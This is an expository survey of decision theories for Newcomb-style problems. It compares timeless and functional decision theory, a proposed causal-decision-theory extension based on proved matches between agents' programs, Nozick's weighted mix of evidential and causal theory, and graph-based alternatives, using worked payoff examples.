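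An agent that reasons this way soon becomes almost certain that it will one-box and that the box is full. *Functional Decision Theory* answers the objection that this certainty gives the agent a good reason to take the extra $1,000. Its example is Fiona, an imaginary agent that follows the paper's theory. However sure Fiona is that the box is full, she can score two-boxing only by supposing that her decision function returns "two-box", and on that supposition the box is probably empty. Second thoughts do not help her, because the predictor has forecast them as part of her deliberation.

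The dominance argument for two-boxing compares payoffs within the same column of the table, where the contents of the box are fixed. When the predictor is perfect, an intervention on N instead compares taking a full box alone with taking an empty box and the $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that every method of evaluating hypothetical actions has its own version of dominance, so the two-boxer's version only restates CDT. This is a fair reply to someone who offers dominance as independent support for CDT, but it also means that TDT's defenders cannot appeal to dominance themselves.

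In everyday decisions, intervening on the logical node instead of the action makes no difference. Nobody has predicted whether the umbrella vendor will wet the sidewalk with her hose, so the only arrow out of her logical node leads to her own action, and TDT and CDT both value each option at $50. *Functional Decision Theory* states that its successor to TDT agrees with CDT and EDT whenever the action, apart from its link to the decision procedure, is correlated with other things only because it causes them.

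### Three places to cut the graph

An agent could also intervene on nodes other than its action and N. In the LessWrong post *Decision theory*, Salamon (2009) compares three kinds of agent that differ in what they imagine changing when they consider an option. The first imagines changing its action, which makes it a causal decision theorist. The second imagines changing its "innards", meaning the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. The third imagines changing the output of the algorithm it runs, as in TDT.

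An agent that intervenes on its own circuitry will one-box in Newcomb's problem. If its circuitry were the one-boxing kind, the predictor would have found this when it scanned the agent's brain, and would have filled the box. This reasoning needs no logical node, because ordinary causal arrows lead from the circuitry to the scan and from there to the money. In the graph of Newcomb's problem with a single disposition node, the agent intervenes on that node.

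The difference between an agent's innards and its output shows up in problems where nobody has scanned the agent, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Two players in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that *Functional Decision Theory* uses, each player receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other player receives nothing. These payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the other player's cooperation in place of a full box.

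Suppose the other player runs the same algorithm as the agent but was built independently and has never examined the agent. If the agent intervenes on its own circuitry, which has no influence on the other player, the probability p that the other player cooperates stays fixed, and defecting is worth $1,000 more, as in CDT. If the agent intervenes on the output of the algorithm, both players' actions change together, and the agent compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting.

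| Node that the agent sets | Newcomb's problem, after a brain scan | Prisoner's dilemma, same algorithm, no scan |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Two-box | Defect |
| Innards | One-box | Defect |
| Output of the algorithm | One-box | Cooperate |

After taking its information into account, each of these agents has to treat the node it sets as unrelated to everything except that node's effects. As a reply under Salamon's post explains, an agent that sets its action must treat the action as unrelated to the predictor's belief, and one that sets its innards must treat them as unrelated to the other player's innards. TDT still makes this assumption, but about a node further back in the graph. If the graph has no arrow from N to the output of some similar algorithm, a TDT agent will treat that algorithm as independent of its own decision.

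The agent's innards, such as its circuitry, could physically have been different, but intervening on them may not avoid the problem of supposing that a fixed computation returned an output it could not have returned. *Functional Decision Theory* examines a related idea, an agent that asks how it would do if it used a different decision function. This agent goes through a list of candidate functions and imitates the best one. But the predictor forecasts the function that the agent really uses, which is the one doing the searching and is not on the list. To work out how much money a candidate would win, the agent has to imagine the predictor behaving as if the real function gave the candidate's answer, which is the kind of supposition it was trying to avoid.

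The location of the cut can also cost an agent money on side bets. Yudkowsky adds a third button to Newcomb's problem, which takes both boxes and bets $100 at 5-for-1 odds that the opaque box is full. Suppose the predictor has filled the box in 63 of 100 past games, and a CDT agent that has not yet worked out its own decision uses 63% as the probability that the box is full. The bet looks worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so the agent presses the third button. Assuming the predictor treats this as two-boxing, the box is empty and the agent leaves with $900. A TDT agent values the third button at $900 from the start.

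Yudkowsky acknowledges that a CDT agent declines the bet if it already knows it will take both boxes, because it then expects an empty box. He objects that CDT agents need to know their decision in advance to choose well. TDT agents do not need this knowledge, because the score of each option already includes what the predictor would have done about that option.

### Why the agent intervenes on N

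Instead of cutting the graph at N, the agent could condition on N, updating its beliefs as if it had learned what its computation returns. In the diagram of Andy's case, both methods would give the same scores, because no arrows run into N for an intervention to delete. The methods can differ when the graph also contains facts that the decision depends on.

Yudkowsky begins his reply to Drescher with one of Drescher's own examples. An agent can choose among actions A1, A2, A3 and so on, each worth the number in its name. The agent works out that A7 is worth 7. When it considers A6, it reasons that it always chooses the most valuable action and knows of one worth 7, so if it chooses A6, then A6 must be worth at least 7. This inference is sound even though A6 is actually worth 6.

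The agent has reasoned backwards, from the decision to the values that produce it. Intervening on N deletes the arrows from those values to the decision, so supposing that the computation returns A6 is no evidence of what A6 is worth. Drescher agreed that TDT avoids this mistake. He had used the example to make the more general point that anyone who reasons about hypothetical actions has to specify which facts to hold fixed.

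*Functional Decision Theory* has a more everyday example, in which a woman can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that she took the $1, you may suspect she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she actually took the $100, she would have been poorer had she taken the $1 instead.

The second step of the procedure, conditioning on the starting state, is not enough to solve this problem, as a numerical example shows. Suppose one envelope pays $7, and another pays $8 if a certain large number is prime and $6 if it is not. The agent has read the number but has not tested it, and thinks it is 10% likely to be prime. The agent believes it will test the number before choosing and then take the better envelope. Its graph therefore has an arrow to N from whether the number is prime.

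If the agent conditions on N = "second envelope", it concludes that the number is prime and scores that envelope at $8. Since this is more than $7, it takes the second envelope without testing the number, which pays only 0.1 × $8 + 0.9 × $6 = $6.20 on average. If it instead intervenes on N, the probability that the number is prime stays at 10%, the second envelope scores $6.20, and the agent takes the first. Knowing its own program and all the digits would not have prevented the mistake the agent makes when it conditions. That information determines whether the number is prime, but the agent has not worked it out.

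A defender of conditioning can correctly answer that this agent has a false belief about itself, since it expects to test the number and then does not. If it knew that it was about to choose without testing, its choice would carry no information about the number, and conditioning would also give $6.20. With conditioning, though, the quality of the decision depends on how well the agent predicts its own deliberation. *Functional Decision Theory* similarly criticizes EDT for making recommendations that depend on the agent's prior beliefs about what it will do. If those beliefs are extreme enough, an EDT agent can end up doing anything.

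Drescher also questioned the choice of N. He suggested that Yudkowsky might simply be assuming the favoured answer to Newcomb's problem by stipulating that a change to one instance of the computation changes all the others. Yudkowsky replied with the argument from the calculators and invited critics to produce a different causal graph that fits the same facts. This is a good defence of the arrows from N to the choice and the prediction, but a causal decision theorist can accept those arrows and still intervene on the action rather than on N.

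Yudkowsky offers a separate argument for the intervention itself, based on testing. A TDT agent that tries two-boxing once, out of curiosity, will find the $1,000 it calculated for that choice. A CDT agent that expects an empty box and tries one-boxing will find a million dollars, unless it changes its prediction for that one occasion. The causal theorist will again insist that an outsider press the button, so the two sides also disagree about which experiment is a fair test.

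### An evidential version of the rule

In the online discussion of Yudkowsky's first outline of TDT, one participant proposed a version without the intervention. The agent considers a strategy (a mapping from inputs to outputs) and provisionally adopts as an axiom that its own program is logically equivalent to that strategy. It then recalculates its probabilities for other logical claims and uses them to calculate the expected utility. This version needs no causal graph, and the participant thought it was simpler than TDT. The participant called it an evidential form of timeless decision theory and Yudkowsky's version the causal form.

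The reply was that a graph lets the agent screen off causes and notice when an influence runs in the opposite direction. For example, a careful pedestrian who crosses only when the road is clear could suppose that her decision procedure returns "cross" and infer that the road must be clear. With a graph, she can see that the state of the road influences her decision, not the other way around.

The two versions agree on the basic Newcomb's problem and on a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. They can disagree when the decision depends on a further fact that the agent has not worked out, as with the envelopes, or when the agent has already observed an effect of N, such as the contents of an open box. Conditioning keeps the observation fixed, whereas Yudkowsky's TDT recalculates what the effect would have been if the output had been different. Someone in the same discussion suggested that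 the difference might vanish for an agent that never updates on its observations, but was not sure that this would work.

The evidential version has a further problem when the agent can prove what it will do. If it can prove that it will one-box, the claim that its computation returns "two-box" has probability zero, so the usual formula for conditioning on that claim would divide by zero. The causal version avoids this problem only because someone has supplied a graph that specifies what each node does for every value of N, so an intervention is still defined. *Functional Decision Theory* mentions that some of the theory's supporters hope for an evidential form of it, but says that nobody has yet defined conditional probabilities for false logical statements.

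### Altair's version and functional decision theory

Altair writes TDT without a separate symbol for intervention. He gives EDT, CDT and TDT the same formula:

chosen action = argmax over a of Σ U(o | a) × P(o | a)

In his account, the theories differ only in how they change the graph before reading off P(o | a). EDT leaves the graph unchanged, and CDT cuts the arrows into the action. TDT adds the logical nodes, treats its own logical node as the decision node, and then cuts the arrows into that node, as CDT would.

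This is the same rule as Yudkowsky's, because conditioning on the value of a node with no incoming arrows gives the same probabilities for everything downstream as setting that value. Altair's notation also clarifies a passage in the 2010 paper where Yudkowsky describes expected utility as "conditional upon" the computation's output, although elsewhere he speaks of counterfactuals and surgery.

Altair works through the prisoner's dilemma instead of Newcomb's problem. If the agent knows that its opponent also runs TDT, the opponent cooperates with probability 1 when the agent does, so the agent cooperates. If the agent knows that its opponent will cooperate regardless, no arrow connects the agent's output with the opponent's action, so the agent defects.

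Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, keeps the intervention on a logical node. Its formula in *Functional Decision Theory* is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G its graph, x its observations, V the utility of the outcome, and E the expected value. The expression inside do( ) names the variable in the agent's model that represents the procedure's output for those inputs. It has the same role as N, but it explicitly specifies which inputs define the computation.

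The paper first considers a more ambitious formula, with an operator that would take any logical statement and describe how things would be if it were true. Such an operator could give the probability of one mathematical conjecture if another were false. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to define it, so FDT uses Pearl's do instead and, like TDT, requires a graph of the logical dependencies as an input.

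The larger change is in how FDT handles observations. Yudkowsky's 2009 formula takes the probabilities given the rest of the universe, then recalculates whatever lies downstream of N. FDT uses the observation to select the variable it intervenes on, rather than conditioning on it in the usual way. An agent that observes y instead of x intervenes on FDT(P, G, y) instead of FDT(P, G, x). In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, so the two rules give the same values.

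FDT's authors also drop the ratification step that Yudkowsky had planned to add to TDT, because they say FDT does not need one. In the 2017 formula, the agent chooses a single action, but they prefer a version in which it chooses a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every observation it might make. They say this makes a difference only in certain dilemmas with several agents, none of which the paper discusses.

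## How CDT+E finds and uses matching decisions

CDT+E is causal decision theory (CDT) with an added test for whether two decision nodes follow the same rule. An agent that finds a match assumes that the matching nodes will all act as it does, and in every other respect it follows CDT. *Timelessness as a Conservative Extension of Causal Decision Theory* proposed CDT+E on LessWrong on 28 May 2014. The site now lists its author only as a deleted account, although the text refers to several authors.

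The E in CDT+E stands for "entanglement", a term the authors took from quantum physics. Two particles that have interacted can give correlated measurements long after they have moved apart. The authors attribute this to the earlier interaction, not to any influence of one measurement on the other. Similarly, they say that the forecast and the choice in Newcomb's problem are linked by the predictor's earlier examination of the agent. Before that examination, even a CDT agent would take a pill that made it one-box, because the pill would cause the predictor to fill the box.

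The authors give only an informal argument for how a CDT+E agent would behave. They had not programmed one, and they asked readers for existing code with which to build and test an agent. They checked a few short proofs with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, but these proofs show only that entanglement sorts decisions into groups.

### When two decisions are entangled

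The proposal treats an agent as a function a that takes beliefs b and a decision d, meaning a choice the agent faces, and returns an action, a(b, d). The agent's preferences must be part of the function, since they are not an input. An agent that likes chocolate and one that hates it are therefore different functions, even if they reason in the same way.

Two agents are entangled over a decision d if

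a₁(b, d) = a₂(b, d) for every b

The authors describe entangled agents as ones that would each do what the other is doing if they traded places and beliefs. Acting alike on one occasion is not enough. Suppose one agent carries an umbrella whenever it thinks the probability of rain is above 0.5, and another does so whenever it thinks the probability is above 0.3. Both carry an umbrella at 0.9 and neither does at 0.1, but at 0.4 only the second does, so they are not entangled. Two agents that both use 0.5 as their threshold are entangled, even if one expects rain today and the other does not.

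In the proofs checked by Coq, each agent has its own decision, d₁ or d₂, and the authors assume that the two are equivalent. This allows for the prisoner's dilemma, where the players sit in different rooms and face matching choices. The authors don't define "equivalent", so someone has to settle which action in one room corresponds to which in the other. If the left button means "cooperate" in one room and "defect" in the other, two players who both press left have made different choices.

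Entanglement has three properties, which follow directly from the equals sign in its definition:

- It is reflexive, meaning that every agent is entangled with itself, since a₁(b, d) = a₁(b, d).
- It is symmetric. If a₁(b, d) = a₂(b, d) for every b, then a₂(b, d) = a₁(b, d) for every b.
- It is transitive. If a₁(b, d) = a₂(b, d) and a₂(b, d) = a₃(b, d) for every b, then a₁(b, d) = a₃(b, d) for every b.

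A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation. Any equivalence relation divides things into classes that do not overlap, much as sharing a birthday divides people into at most 366 groups. Here it divides the decision nodes of a causal graph, so each node belongs to exactly one class.

Like subjunctive dependence, and unlike the physical analogy that inspired it, entanglement does not require a common past. Two people may behave similarly because they had the same upbringing and still not be entangled, since some belief would lead them to act differently from each other.

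### From matching code to a choice

The agent starts with a causal graph that contains the relevant decision nodes, each written as a function from its causal inputs to its output. It also has to know which decision it is making and where that decision is in the graph.

1. Compare its own node with the other nodes and look for a proof that they are entangled.
2. Collect every node for which it finds a proof. Together with its own node, these form its class.
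3. Suppose that the whole class takes some action, and calculate the effects as CDT would.
4. Repeat for each available action, and choose the one with the highest expected utility.

The authors state the choice rule only as a slogan. In the notation used for the other theories, where n₁ to nₖ are the nodes in the agent's class, it is:

chosen action = argmax over a of Σ U(o) × P(o | do(n₁ = a, n₂ = a, …, nₖ = a))

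If no other node matches the agent's, the class has one member and the formula becomes CDT's. In this sense, CDT+E is a conservative extension of CDT, a term from logic for an addition that leaves every earlier result in place.

The authors call testing the nodes in pairs simple but inefficient. A graph with 20 decision nodes has 190 pairs, but the agent needs to test only the 19 that include its own node. Matching is transitive, so any two nodes that match its own also match each other. Most of the computation goes into searching for a proof for each pair.

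The agent looks for that proof in the text of the two programs. It represents each program as a syntax tree, a diagram with an operation at the top and the things it operates on underneath. It then tries to make the two trees identical by renaming variables, a procedure that logicians call unification. Suppose the two programs are:

- a₁(b, d): one-box if value(b, d, one) > value(b, d, both), otherwise two-box
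- a₂(p, q): one-box if value(p, q, one) > value(p, q, both), otherwise two-box

Replacing p with b and q with d turns the second program into the first, if "value" names the same subroutine in both. The variables stand for any beliefs and any decision, so the match means that the programs agree on every input. The agent learns this without finding out what either program does on any particular input.

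This method also avoids a regress. If an agent tried to work out the forecast by running the predictor's program, that program might simulate the agent, which would then run the predictor's program, and so on without end. With this method, the agent compares two finite texts, which takes a finite time even if each describes a program that reasons about the other.

### Newcomb's problem with an exact copy

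Suppose Andy follows CDT+E and the predictor again runs an exact copy of him. His graph has nodes for the copy's choice and his own, with arrows from both to his payoff. He compares the two programs, finds that they match, and puts both nodes in his class.

Andy no longer considers a mismatch between his choice and the copy's, so only two of the four cells in the payoff table remain. He gets $1,000,000 if the class one-boxes and $1,000 if it two-boxes, so he one-boxes, as under TDT. The copy has the same graph and program, so it finds the same match and makes the same choice.

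The usual 99% accuracy is easy to add if the error occurs after the copy has chosen, for example if the predictor misreads the copy's answer 1% of the time. The misreading happens at a later node, which Andy doesn't intervene on, so both options have the same values as under TDT. But if the predictor reached 99% accuracy by studying Andy's past behaviour, Andy would have no program to compare with his own. The paper suggests that a later version could assign probabilities to entanglement, but the version it describes works with proofs.

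Even if the predictor runs an exact copy of Andy, Andy's graph has to show the copy as a decision-maker. The predictor's full program might load a scan, start a simulation, record the answer and move some money, so as a whole it looks nothing like Andy's program. CDT+E can find the match only if the graph has a separate node for the part that simulates him, and the paper's claim about Newcomb's problem is conditional on such a graph.

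### Stronger and weaker versions

The definition above compares two agents on one decision. The authors also define strong entanglement, which requires them to agree on every decision as well as every belief:

a₁(b, d) = a₂(b, d) for every b and every d

Strongly entangled agents are the same function, with the same values, running in different places. They can recognize each other even when they face different problems. This is meant to handle counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that involves what the agent would do if a coin had landed the other way. Because the members of a strong class may have different options, the agent chooses a list with an action for each member, and every member is supposed to compute the same list.

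A single difference in preferences can rule out strong entanglement. The agent that likes chocolate and the one that hates it would choose different desserts, so they aren't strongly entangled, and neither would rely on the other to make a matching choice, even in a game that has nothing to do with chocolate. The authors say the weaker definition of entanglement still lets them cooperate in such a game.

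This depends on what counts as a belief. The weaker definition still requires agreement for every b, and one possible b is that the experimenter gives chocolate to anyone who cooperates. Given that belief, the two agents might well choose differently, so they wouldn't be entangled even over the prisoner's dilemma. To get the intended result, the description of the decision has to specify everything either player could receive, or the definition has to exclude beliefs about side effects. The paper includes neither restriction, although one of them would probably be easy to add.

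They hoped to find a version that would handle counterfactual mugging without making cooperation so fragile. In the discussion under the post, an author offered a candidate that compares two agents on just the two decisions they face:

a₁(b, d₁) = a₂(b, d₁) and a₁(b, d₂) = a₂(b, d₂) for every b

The author pointed out that this relation is not transitive. Suppose three agents would always act as follows, whatever they believed.

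| | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma | Chewing-gum case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | One-box | Cooperate | Chew |
| Ben | One-box | Cooperate | Abstain |
| Cal | Two-box | Cooperate | Abstain |

Ann faces Newcomb's problem, Ben the prisoner's dilemma, and Cal the choice about gum. Ann and Ben agree on both their problems, so they are entangled. Ben and Cal are entangled for the same reason. But Ann and Cal disagree about Newcomb's problem and about gum, so they are not entangled.

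With this relation, agents no longer divide into classes. Ben would suppose that Ann and Cal both follow the same rule as he does, while Ann would suppose this only of Ben. Ann and Ben are entangled but would optimize over different groups, so they might not arrive at the same list of actions. The authors did not know whether giving up transitivity would make an agent do worse in actual games, but it does require a new version of the procedure's second step.

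### A shared parent or a proved match

Yudkowsky has the agent set N, the logical node above both Andy's choice and the copy's. CDT+E instead sets the two choice nodes directly, so it can score an action without N.

If both choices follow N exactly and N has no other effects, the two methods give the same scores. Setting N to "one-box" fixes both choices at "one-box" and changes nothing else, and setting the two choices directly does the same.

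The scores can differ if the copy's hardware is unreliable. Suppose the hardware returns the opposite of the program's answer 1% of the time. TDT sets N and leaves the hardware's error rate unchanged, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. If a CDT+E agent uses one node for both the copy's program and its hardware, setting that node also removes the fault, and one-boxing seems worth $1,000,000. The agent can correct this by giving the hardware a separate node downstream of the program. In both theories, the agent should set only the program's output and leave later errors possible.

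A shared parent node also keeps an agent's probabilities consistent even when the matching computations are not the agent's own, as with Yudkowsky's two calculators. The choice rule of CDT+E does not do this. Someone watching two other players who are exact copies of each other, with the same beliefs, needs such a node to expect them to choose alike.

The pairwise test could show the observer that the players match, but the rule uses matches only to decide which nodes move with the observer's own. The observer would still have to add a logical node above each class of matching players, as TDT would. The two proposals complement each other here, because TDT needs somebody to decide which nodes should have a common parent and CDT+E has a test for that. The authors claim only that their agent behaves as TDT does in Newcomb's problem, with less human intervention in the reasoning.

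A proof that Andy and his copy make matching decisions doesn't settle the dispute with causal decision theorists. They can still imagine something outside interfering with Andy alone, whereas under CDT+E one imagines the same interference with both him and the copy. This is physically possible, since someone could press the same button in two rooms, and it sounds less strange than supposing that a fixed computation returned a different answer. But a causal theorist can accept the proof and still ask why interfering with Andy should mean interfering with his copy too. The authors answer by appealing to their standard of rationality, which is to minimize regret over what one could have won, and not to anything they prove about entanglement.

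### The same rule with different beliefs

The proof of entanglement shows that two agents would act alike if they had the same beliefs, but the choice rule relies on their actually acting alike. That a₁(b, d) = a₂(b, d) for every b does not imply that a₁(b₁, d) = a₂(b₂, d) when b₁ and b₂ are different.

Things can go wrong in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor makes Andy's copy believe that the transparent box holds $2,000,000. The amounts count as beliefs, so Andy and the copy are still entangled. The copy takes both boxes because it expects $2,000,000 from doing so and only $1,000,000 from one-boxing. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty.

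Andy knows about the trick and should take both boxes, which gives him $1,000. If he applies the rule as written, he supposes that the copy will do whatever he does. He then values one-boxing at $1,000,000, takes only the opaque box, and gets nothing. TDT avoids this mistake because the copy has a different input and so does not share Andy's logical node.

The authors were aware that beliefs matter, since in their slogan the members of a class act together "subject to our respective belief structures". But they do not explain how this qualification enters the calculation. In Newcomb's problem, they simply restrict the agent to worlds in which both versions make the same decision.

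The simplest repair is to require matching beliefs. If b₁ and b₂ are the same, the definition guarantees the same action. How the agents formed their beliefs doesn't matter, because only the beliefs enter the function. The beliefs don't have to be identical, since a copy that runs at seven o'clock and an original that chooses at eight may have different beliefs about the time without this affecting their choice. But to show that a difference is harmless, the agent has to reason about how the program uses its inputs, which it can't learn from a match between two texts.

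Alternatively, the agent could choose a policy for the whole class that each member applies to its own beliefs. This does not solve the problem of the deceived copy. The best policy from Andy's point of view is to one-box if you believe the transparent box holds $2,000,000 and two-box if you believe it holds $1,000. If both followed it, the copy would one-box, the predictor would fill the box, and Andy would leave with $1,001,000. But the copy will not follow it, because it does not know about the trick and sees no reason to give up $2,000,000. A policy for the class is useful only if all its members would choose the same one, and members who disagree about the situation may not.

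Members can also disagree because each knows its own position. Suppose two copies of a program manage the north and south stalls at a market, and each wants money for its own stall. If both open early, the north stall earns $100 and the south stall earns nothing. If both open late, each earns $40. Each copy supposes that the other will do as it does, so the north copy opens early and the south copy opens late. Both suppositions are wrong, even though the copies run the same code.

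If both copies wanted to maximize total earnings, they would open early and take $100 instead of $80. Under the slogan, an agent maximizes utility "for the equivalence class", which could mean this total or the agent's own share. This ambiguity hardly matters in Newcomb's problem, because the copy has no use for money.

### Equivalent programs that look different

Matching decisions are also hard to find when two programs always give the same answer but use different code. Suppose the predictor rewrites Andy's program before running it, changing "one-box if x > y" to "one-box if y < x". The two conditions are equivalent, but their syntax trees have different operators at the top, and renaming variables can't turn one into the other.

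If Andy relies on matching syntax trees, the predictor's different programming style will keep him from finding a proof. His class will contain only himself, so he will reason as CDT does and take both boxes. The rewritten program gives the same answer as his, so the predictor will have left the opaque box empty, and he will get $1,000. An otherwise identical agent that knew how to reverse an inequality would have found the match and won $1,000,000.

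The definition of entanglement does not have this limitation, because it refers only to what the programs return. Any valid proof that they agree is enough, so an agent can use better methods than renaming. For example, it could put both programs into a standard form before comparing them, or apply known rules of arithmetic. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time and a program that calculates n × (n + 1) / 2 have very different syntax trees, but Coq can verify a proof by induction that they always agree. The authors mention proof search as well as unification, and acknowledge that it may need a lot of computing power.

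No collection of methods will catch every case, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function. To see why, suppose somebody had a procedure that decided whether any two agents were entangled. Take any computer program P, and consider two agents facing Newcomb's problem:

- A always one-boxes.
- B counts the characters needed to write down its beliefs, runs P for that number of steps, and two-boxes if P has stopped by then. Otherwise it one-boxes.

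Both agents always return an answer. If P never stops, B always one-boxes and is entangled with A. If P stops after 5,000 steps, B two-boxes whenever its beliefs are at least 5,000 characters long, so A and B are not entangled. The procedure would therefore reveal, for any program P, whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

The argument requires that beliefs can be arbitrarily long. If an agent had only finitely many possible sets of beliefs, one could run both programs on each set and compare the results. This would rarely be practical, since even an agent whose beliefs were just the answers to 300 yes-or-no questions would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets of beliefs, far more than anyone could check.

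Because its proofs are sound, CDT+E never wrongly treats two nodes as entangled, but it can miss matches. When it misses one, it treats the other agent as independent even though both would act the same way. The authors consider an improved agent that demands a proof either that it is entangled with another agent or that it is not. They note that this would require the principle of the excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. Coq's logic does not assume this principle, because a proof of "P or not P" in Coq must establish one of the two.

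Adding the principle as an axiom would not let Andy determine which alternative is true. He could use it to reason by cases, which helps when the same action is best in both. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better if the predictor's program matches his and two-boxing is better if its forecast is independent of his choice, so knowing that one of these must hold is not enough for him to choose.

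## Other ways of adding evidence to causal decision theory

A CDT+E agent takes one box only if it can prove that the predictor's program matches its own. Several other proposals don't require this proof, because they let the agent use its own choice as evidence about the prediction. Some add the evidence to the final score, and others change the causal graph. All of them need a reason to count this evidence when CDT is right to ignore many other correlations.

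### A weighted sum of the two theories

Nozick returned to Newcomb's problem in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He noticed that people's answers depend on how much money the transparent box holds. Few people take both boxes when it holds $1, and few leave it behind when it holds $900,000. Neither standard theory fits this pattern. CDT favours two-boxing even for $1, while EDT with a 99% accurate predictor favours one-boxing for any amount below $980,000.

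Nozick concluded that both kinds of reasoning have some force and that a decision should reflect both. He proposed multiplying the evidential and the causal expected utility of an action by weights and adding the results. (He later added a third term for what an action symbolizes, which is left out here.) If the weights add up to 1 and w is the evidential one, the rule is:

value of action a = w × (EDT value of a) + (1 − w) × (CDT value of a)

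In the standard problem, EDT puts one-boxing ahead by $979,000 and CDT puts two-boxing ahead by $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher weighted score if

w × $979,000 > (1 − w) × $1,000

which is true whenever w is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%. An agent that is 99.8% causal and 0.2% evidential will take one box. More generally, if the transparent box holds T dollars and the predictor's accuracy is q, the agent one-boxes when w is greater than T / ((2q − 1) × $1,000,000). With q at 99%, this gives:

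| Money in the transparent box | Evidential weight needed for one-boxing |
|---|---|
| $1 | about 0.0001% |
| $1,000 | about 0.1% |
| $490,000 | 50% |
| $900,000 | about 92% |

An agent that weights the theories equally switches from one box to two at $490,000, so the rule can reproduce the pattern that Nozick noticed.

Choosing the weights is much harder. If they are the agent's degrees of confidence in the two theories, someone who is 99% sure that CDT is correct has to one-box, because the options differ by almost a million dollars in expected value under EDT and by only a thousand under CDT. A confident causal theorist will object that a mistaken theory's large numbers are no reason to follow it. Nozick held that each principle was legitimate in its own right, so he did not think the weights measured only uncertainty, but his view does not determine what they should be.

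One could also infer a person's weights from their choices. For example, someone who switches at $98,000 has an evidential weight of 10%. But inferring the weight this way doesn't show that 10% is reasonable.

A single fixed weight also applies to every correlation. If chewing gum is bad enough news about one's genes, an agent with a small evidential weight will give up harmless gum for the same reason that it takes one box. The agent could use a weight of zero for gum and a larger one for Newcomb's problem, but it would then need a rule for telling the two cases apart, and its different choices would come from that rule rather than from the weighting itself.

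### Edges that carry correlations

In the online discussion of CDT+E, one participant suggested adding the evidence to the graph instead. Ordinary arrows would still represent causes, and a new kind of edge would represent correlations. To evaluate an action, the agent would follow the arrows as CDT does, but would also use the correlation edges to update on its decision. It could learn these edges from data rather than by comparing programs, and the correlations could be imperfect. With an edge for the 99% correlation between choice and forecast, each option gets the same score as it does under EDT.

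Pearl's graphs already include an edge for correlations, the two-headed arrow. A two-headed arrow between X and Y means they have at least one hidden common cause. It is shorthand for a graph with an extra node H and arrows from H to both X and Y. In Newcomb's problem, H is the agent's disposition.

Under Pearl's rules, intervening on the choice cuts this two-headed arrow, because it cuts the arrow from H, and the agent goes back to two-boxing. The proposal needs an edge that survives the intervention.

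Keeping every two-headed arrow would give worse results than EDT. Suppose the umbrella vendor leaves rain out of her graph and draws a two-headed arrow between the wet sidewalk and her sales. When she considers using the hose, she follows the arrow from her action to the sidewalk, and then the two-headed arrow from the sidewalk to her sales. She concludes that hosing the sidewalk will raise her expected takings to $82, a mistake that a vendor using EDT avoids.

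The agent could keep an edge only if it is attached to the agent's own decision. This would solve the vendor's problem, but the agent would also keep the edge between chewing gum and throat abscesses, and so would refuse the gum.

The discussion also pointed out that a correlation can have other sources, such as feedback between two variables, and that different sources imply different patterns of independence. Suppose a headache affects the agent's choice but has no direct effect on the forecast. If the choice and the forecast are correlated only through a hidden common cause, learning of the headache gives no evidence about the forecast. If they influence each other until they reach an equilibrium, the headache also changes the forecast by changing the choice. An edge that survives interventions behaves like feedback, since changing the variable at either end changes the other. But Newcomb's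 problem rules out feedback, because the predictor has already left by the time the agent chooses.

Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, reaches one-boxing with a more carefully defined edge called an epistemic contour. A contour is a one-to-one function between the values of two variables, so you can work out either value from the other. Poellinger uses contours for non-causal knowledge, such as logical or mathematical relations and different descriptions of the same thing. For example, heating a room to 20 degrees Celsius also makes it 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but neither temperature reading causes the other.

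Intervening on a variable leaves its contours in place, so the new value passes along the contour to the other variable, and from there to that variable's effects. If a contour connects the choice to a perfect forecast, then do(one-box) fills the box and do(two-box) leaves it empty. A contour cannot represent a 99% correlation by itself, because it is a deterministic function, but one could put the error in an ordinary arrow from the perfect forecast to the contents of the box.

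To prevent contradictions, Poellinger requires the modeller to merge all variables connected by contours into a single node and check that the resulting graph has no loops. A graph of the standard Newcomb's problem passes this test because the merged node for choice and forecast has an arrow to the payoff and nothing leads back. If the agent can see into the opaque box before choosing, however, arrows run from the forecast to the contents, from the contents to what the agent sees, and from there to the choice. Merging the choice and the forecast turns this chain into a loop, so the graph fails.

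The contour resembles an entanglement class in that intervening on one member changes the others. But CDT+E requires a proof that two programs match, whereas the modeller has to supply a contour from background knowledge. Poellinger says contours connect variables that nobody can modify separately. That holds for the two temperature scales, but an outsider could press a button for the agent without changing yesterday's forecast. One can reply that his graphs represent what an agent believes, and that an agent certain of the predictor will never treat its choice and the forecast as separable. But a two-boxer does treat them as separable, so the contour expresses the one-boxer's position without giving a reason to adopt it.

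### Drawing the prediction after the choice

A simpler proposal from the same discussion leaves both CDT's formula and the rule for interventions unchanged. In this proposal, arrows run from the choice to the prediction and from both to the payoff. Intervening on the choice leaves the arrow to the prediction in place, so CDT itself recommends one-boxing.

The graph's defender argued that only this graph fits the story. If the choice and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff and nothing else connects them, they are independent, and the predictor could not be accurate. Others answered that the usual graph also has a node for the agent's innards, which explains the accuracy. The defender replied that an intervention cuts the link between the innards and the choice, which allows an agent with a one-boxer's innards to take both boxes. No such agent can exist if the predictor is perfect.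 On this view, a predictor that never errs is in effect a time traveller, and the prediction belongs after the choice in the graph even though it comes earlier in time.

The obvious objection is that the arrow from choice to prediction no longer represents a physical cause, as an experiment with randomly assigned choices would show. If arrows can represent something other than causes, a modeller could also draw one from chewing gum to the gene, and not chewing would then be the better choice under CDT. A defender could correctly reply that the gum story has no perfect predictor, but then someone has to decide from the story which correlations should get a backward arrow before CDT can give the right answer.

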